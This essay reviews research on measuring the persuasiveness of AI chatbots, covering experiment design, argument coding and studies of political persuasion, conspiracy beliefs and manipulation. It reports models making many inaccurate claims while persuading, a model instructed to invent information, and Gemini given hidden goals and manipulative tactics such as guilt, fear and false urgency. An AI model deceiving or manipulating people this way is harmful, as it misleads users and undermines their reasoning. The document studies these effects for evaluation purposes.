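For the experiment, 220 people would read each argument, and another 880 people per policy would give their opinion without reading one. That makes 61,600 sets of answers. If each participant answered about three policies, the researchers would need about 20,500 people, slightly fewer than Broockman and colleagues recruited. At the earlier rate of $2.13 per reading, paying participants would cost about $131,000. Paying the psychologists would cost another $20,000 if they took 10 minutes per argument.

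The analysis should compare arguments only with others for the same policy. People are easier to persuade about some policies than others, and an expert who knows which ones could achieve a good correlation across all 200 arguments without being able to tell a strong argument from a weak one. With 200 arguments, a true correlation of 0.40 would typically appear as about 0.36, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.23 to 0.48. That is precise enough to show whether experts' judgements are useful, but it may not be enough to show that experts are better than an AI judge that scores slightly lower. That comparison would need more arguments.

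Researchers would also have to decide whether attitudes are the right outcome to measure. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In the petition experiments with chatbots, however, the strategies that changed attitudes most did not gather the most signatures. Adding a real petition for a few of the 20 policies would show whether experts predict behaviour any better than they predict attitude change.

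## What is learned by coding arguments and measuring attitudes together?

By coding arguments and measuring attitudes with the same texts, researchers can check whether arguments with a particular feature tend to have larger effects. For example, a survey might show that argument B raised support for a city-centre charge more than argument A did, and coding might show that B contains more facts, but neither result alone shows whether the facts made B more persuasive. Studies so far suggest that language models persuade people largely by giving them many relevant facts and reasons, some of which are wrong. Language models did most of the coding in these studies.

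### How the two methods fit together

Suppose researchers have 200 arguments for the charge. They run a randomised experiment to estimate each argument's effect. Separately, coders record each argument's features, such as whether it cites statistics. The coders mustn't know the effects, because a coder who knows that an argument worked may look harder for its strengths. The researchers then compare the effects of arguments with and without each feature.

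Randomly assigning people to arguments makes the comparison between arguments fair, but not the comparison between features such as statistics, because the features were not assigned to arguments at random. Suppose two models wrote 100 arguments each, and every argument by the better model raises support by 6 points while every argument by the weaker one raises it by 2, with or without statistics. If the better model cites statistics more often, arguments with statistics will raise support more on average, even though the statistics have no effect.

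| | Arguments with statistics | Arguments without statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Better model (6 points each) | 80 | 20 |
| Weaker model (2 points each) | 20 | 80 |
| **Average effect** | **5.2 points** | **2.8 points** |

Arguments with statistics look 2.4 points more persuasive, even though the statistics have no effect. Comparing only arguments by the same model would fix this error, but it wouldn't help if, for example, a model cited statistics mainly for its strongest points.

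Conversations are harder to analyse because the participant's replies affect what the model writes. A curious person asks questions and gets facts in reply, while a stubborn one may lead the model to try guilt or flattery. The codes then partly reflect how easy the person was to persuade.

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomising the feature. They could have one model write every argument twice, with and without statistics, and randomly assign readers to a version. Any reliable difference in attitude change must then come from the instruction to the model. The difference may not come from the statistics alone, because a model that leaves them out has to write something else. Coding both versions shows what else changed.

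### Different texts, similar effects

The simplest way to combine the methods is to code arguments from a finished experiment. Anthropic's 2024 experiment found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3 Opus and human writers. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared the two sets of arguments using formulas and word lists. One formula estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

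grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Claude's arguments were about a school year harder to read than the human ones, with average grade levels of 13.3 and 12.2. Claude's arguments also had a more varied vocabulary and more moral language, with an average moral language score of 12.1 compared with 9.9. The emotional tone was almost identical.

The analysis overstates how certain these differences are because it counts the same texts more than once. It uses 672 responses to Claude's arguments, but 56 claims and four prompts make only 224 arguments, each with three readers. All the word counts the paper quotes are multiples of three, so "safely", which it counts three times in the human arguments, probably appears once. Tripling the data makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.7. The overall differences in complexity and moral language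 are large enough to remain significant after a correction, but some smaller ones, such as Claude's greater use of words about care, probably aren't.

Complexity and moral language could both affect persuasion but cancel out, if Claude's hard sentences made its arguments less persuasive by about as much as its moral language made them more persuasive. Carrasco-Farré raises this possibility but doesn't claim to have shown what causes persuasion. Comparing two groups of writers can't show whether the effects cancel out or don't exist. Relating each argument's codes to the attitude change it produced would be better in principle, but three readers per argument are too few.

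### Counting claims in 91,000 conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data in their 2025 study of 19 models and 707 political issues, and they randomised the models' instructions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns (nine minutes on average), and rated it again. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some took part in more than one.

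Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller. About two-fifths of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

The team also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Estimated gain, in points out of 100 |
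|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Using a second model to pick the most promising reply each turn | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |

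Picking replies made a small model, one that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The instruction to use facts was the most persuasive of eight randomly assigned strategies. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy as an expression of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

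To find out why, the researchers counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers scored only 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

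Those correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose messages spread evenly from no claims to ten and from completely inaccurate to completely accurate, and extreme cases are easy to tell apart. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o. The scoring should still be good enough for averages over thousands of conversations, but it is less reliable for any single message.

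Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99), partly because there were only eight strategies.

This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation between codes and effects. The researchers assigned strategies at random, so the differences in how many claims each strategy produced can't be due to curious participants asking for facts. But an instruction to use evidence may also make a model more specific or more confident, and those qualities, rather than the number of claims, could explain the change in attitudes.

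The results for picking replies suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. In the open models, this method added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The second model may have picked replies with better claims rather than many more of them, or replies that were persuasive in some way the researchers didn't code. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

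### Do false claims persuade better?

Most of the claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

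False claims might be more persuasive because a model that invents evidence can produce whatever statistic best supports its argument. Alternatively, a model that makes many claims may run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less so.

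This was a weak test, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. Together, these results suggest the errors are mostly a by-product of making so many claims. Anthropic's 2024 experiment suggests the opposite, since its most persuasive arguments came from the prompt that allowed the model to make things up.

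People are given false information in either case. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Taking the facts away

Removing the facts is a more direct way to test whether they matter. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the model tried to talk them out of it. The size of the effect was surprising because many psychologists had assumed that evidence does little to change such beliefs. The evidence might have changed people's minds, but so might the polite conversation or trust in a seemingly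 neutral machine.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by randomly assigning 1,290 Americans to versions of the conversation that changed one feature at a time. On average, participants began 82% confident that their theory was true.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
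| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts and reasoned arguments was clearly weaker than the standard one. Most groups had about 130 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 6 or 7 points but not a smaller one. A warning could therefore reduce the effect by a few points without a clear difference appearing in this experiment. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. A full conversation reduced it by 14.6 points, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

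GPT-4o then rated the AI's opening message in each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers combined into five broader ones. The ratings confirmed that the model used less evidence when told to avoid it, by 1.9 standard deviations, but it also used more stories and metaphors, by 1.8 standard deviations. Some of the lost effect may therefore come from the stories and metaphors the model used in place of facts. Measuring attitudes alone would not have revealed this second difference between the two versions.

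The version with short replies, which had about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, complicates the finding about the number of claims. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have made it about 2.6 points less effective, but its estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than the standard version's (95% interval −1.5 to 6.9). That rate was measured on political opinions and may not apply to conspiracy theories. More facts may also have added little once the model had answered the reasons people had just given.

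### What happens during the conversation

Some participants in the 2024 conspiracy experiments weren't convinced at all. Pete Brown, Claire Wardle and David Scales studied the transcripts, including participants' replies to the chatbot. They found that resistance was central to the conversations of those most invested in their theories. In their account of this analysis, Wardle and colleagues quote participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Others argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots.

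Wardle and colleagues conclude that researchers may credit an argument with an effect that really depends on what people think of the chatbot. They also point out that the chatbot wrote 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. A before-and-after survey could not have revealed that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as open questions and affirmations, although nobody had told it to use that method.

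The transcripts can't show that seeing the chatbot as naive caused the resistance, because people who had already decided to reject its arguments may have called it naive to dismiss them. It is better to ask people what they think of AI before they talk to it, as Costello and colleagues did in three experiments with 2,594 people in total. The conversation's effect was about 2 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by almost 11 points more than the control group.

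Researchers can also ask for people's opinions during the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks participants after every message from the AI how far they agree with a statement. GPT-5 wrote the persuasive messages, and a related model, GPT-5.1, scored each one from 0 to 2 for logic, emotion and credibility.

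A computer sorted 84 participants into two groups by how their opinions had moved. The 44 people in one group moved about 4 points out of 100 on average. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and some of that change had faded by the end. The average across all participants is about 23 points, which may describe few of them. However, the sorting method would have produced two groups from almost any data, so the divide may be less sharp than it looks.

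In an analysis of 32 conversations, appeals to credibility, such as quoting a doctor, were associated with less persuasion. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear relationship with persuasion. The credibility result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), but Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study.

Appeals to credibility may put people off, or GPT-5 may have turned to them when its other arguments weren't working. Opinions recorded after each message could help show whether the appeals came before or after persuasion faltered, but this analysis averages the scores over the whole conversation. A better test would be to randomly choose the type of appeal for each message and measure how the person's next answer changed.

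### Why manipulation needs both measures

To measure manipulation, researchers need to code what the chatbot did as well as measure how the person's attitude changed. For example, one chatbot might falsely tell a resident that the neighbours will despise anyone who opposes the city-centre charge, and the resident laughs it off. Another might win the resident over with accurate figures on bus journey times. An attitude survey would show a large effect for the second chatbot and none for the first, even though only the first tried to manipulate the resident.

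*It's the Thought that Counts* tests only for attempts to persuade, which it defines as any text with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. It counts failed attempts because a message that leaves one person unmoved may still work on someone more vulnerable, or on a few people out of millions. The main tests used 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for violence, and GPT-4o coded whether each message a model sent to a simulated person was an attempt to persuade them of the statement.

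Three researchers also coded a sample of the messages. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 84% of the time (kappa = 0.66), while agreement among the three researchers was 0.57. GPT-4o could usually tell an attempt from a non-attempt, but it did no better than chance at grading an attempt's strength on a 100-point scale, which is a good reason to keep the code to yes or no.

GPT-4o had several roles in these tests, including coding its own attempts to persuade, so it might have judged them leniently. To check for this, the researchers had five models code the same conversations on the most harmful topics. The models found attempts to persuade in 56% to 65% of GPT-4o's opening messages, and GPT-4o's own figure was 64%.

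Some attempts to persuade aren't manipulative, such as an honest argument for giving up smoking. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. They measured manipulative conduct and its effects separately, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

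Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half it was instructed only not to deceive. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

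The researchers consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, then chose eight tactics to look for, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. A language model coded Gemini's responses in the policy conversations. The researchers checked the model's coding on a separate set of 499 responses, which they, crowd workers and experts had labelled.

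Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet on policy issues, people in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their opinions or took action. Gemini beat the cards on most measures with either set of instructions.

The instructions sometimes made a difference on other topics. Participants were more likely to become surer of their investment choice, or to switch to the other health supplement, when Gemini was told to manipulate them. But the researchers coded only the policy conversations, so they can't show how often Gemini used the tactics in the other conversations.

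In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. No tactic was significantly correlated with what people did. These correlations have the same weakness as the result for credibility, because Gemini may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that a model's conduct might predict its effects. Developers can observe conduct before release, so a reliable link would have let them anticipate a model's likely impact. The researchers conclude that developers need to measure both conduct and effects. In the company's announcement, King (2026) describes the work as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". Akbulut and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that an online experiment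 is necessarily removed from real life.

The paper calls the effect it measures "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to honest arguments in the same conversation. To isolate the effect of a tactic such as guilt, researchers would have to add it to randomly chosen conversations and keep everything else as similar as possible. This would be ethical only when little is at stake. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investments and supplements, and required participants to pass a quiz about the deception before leaving.
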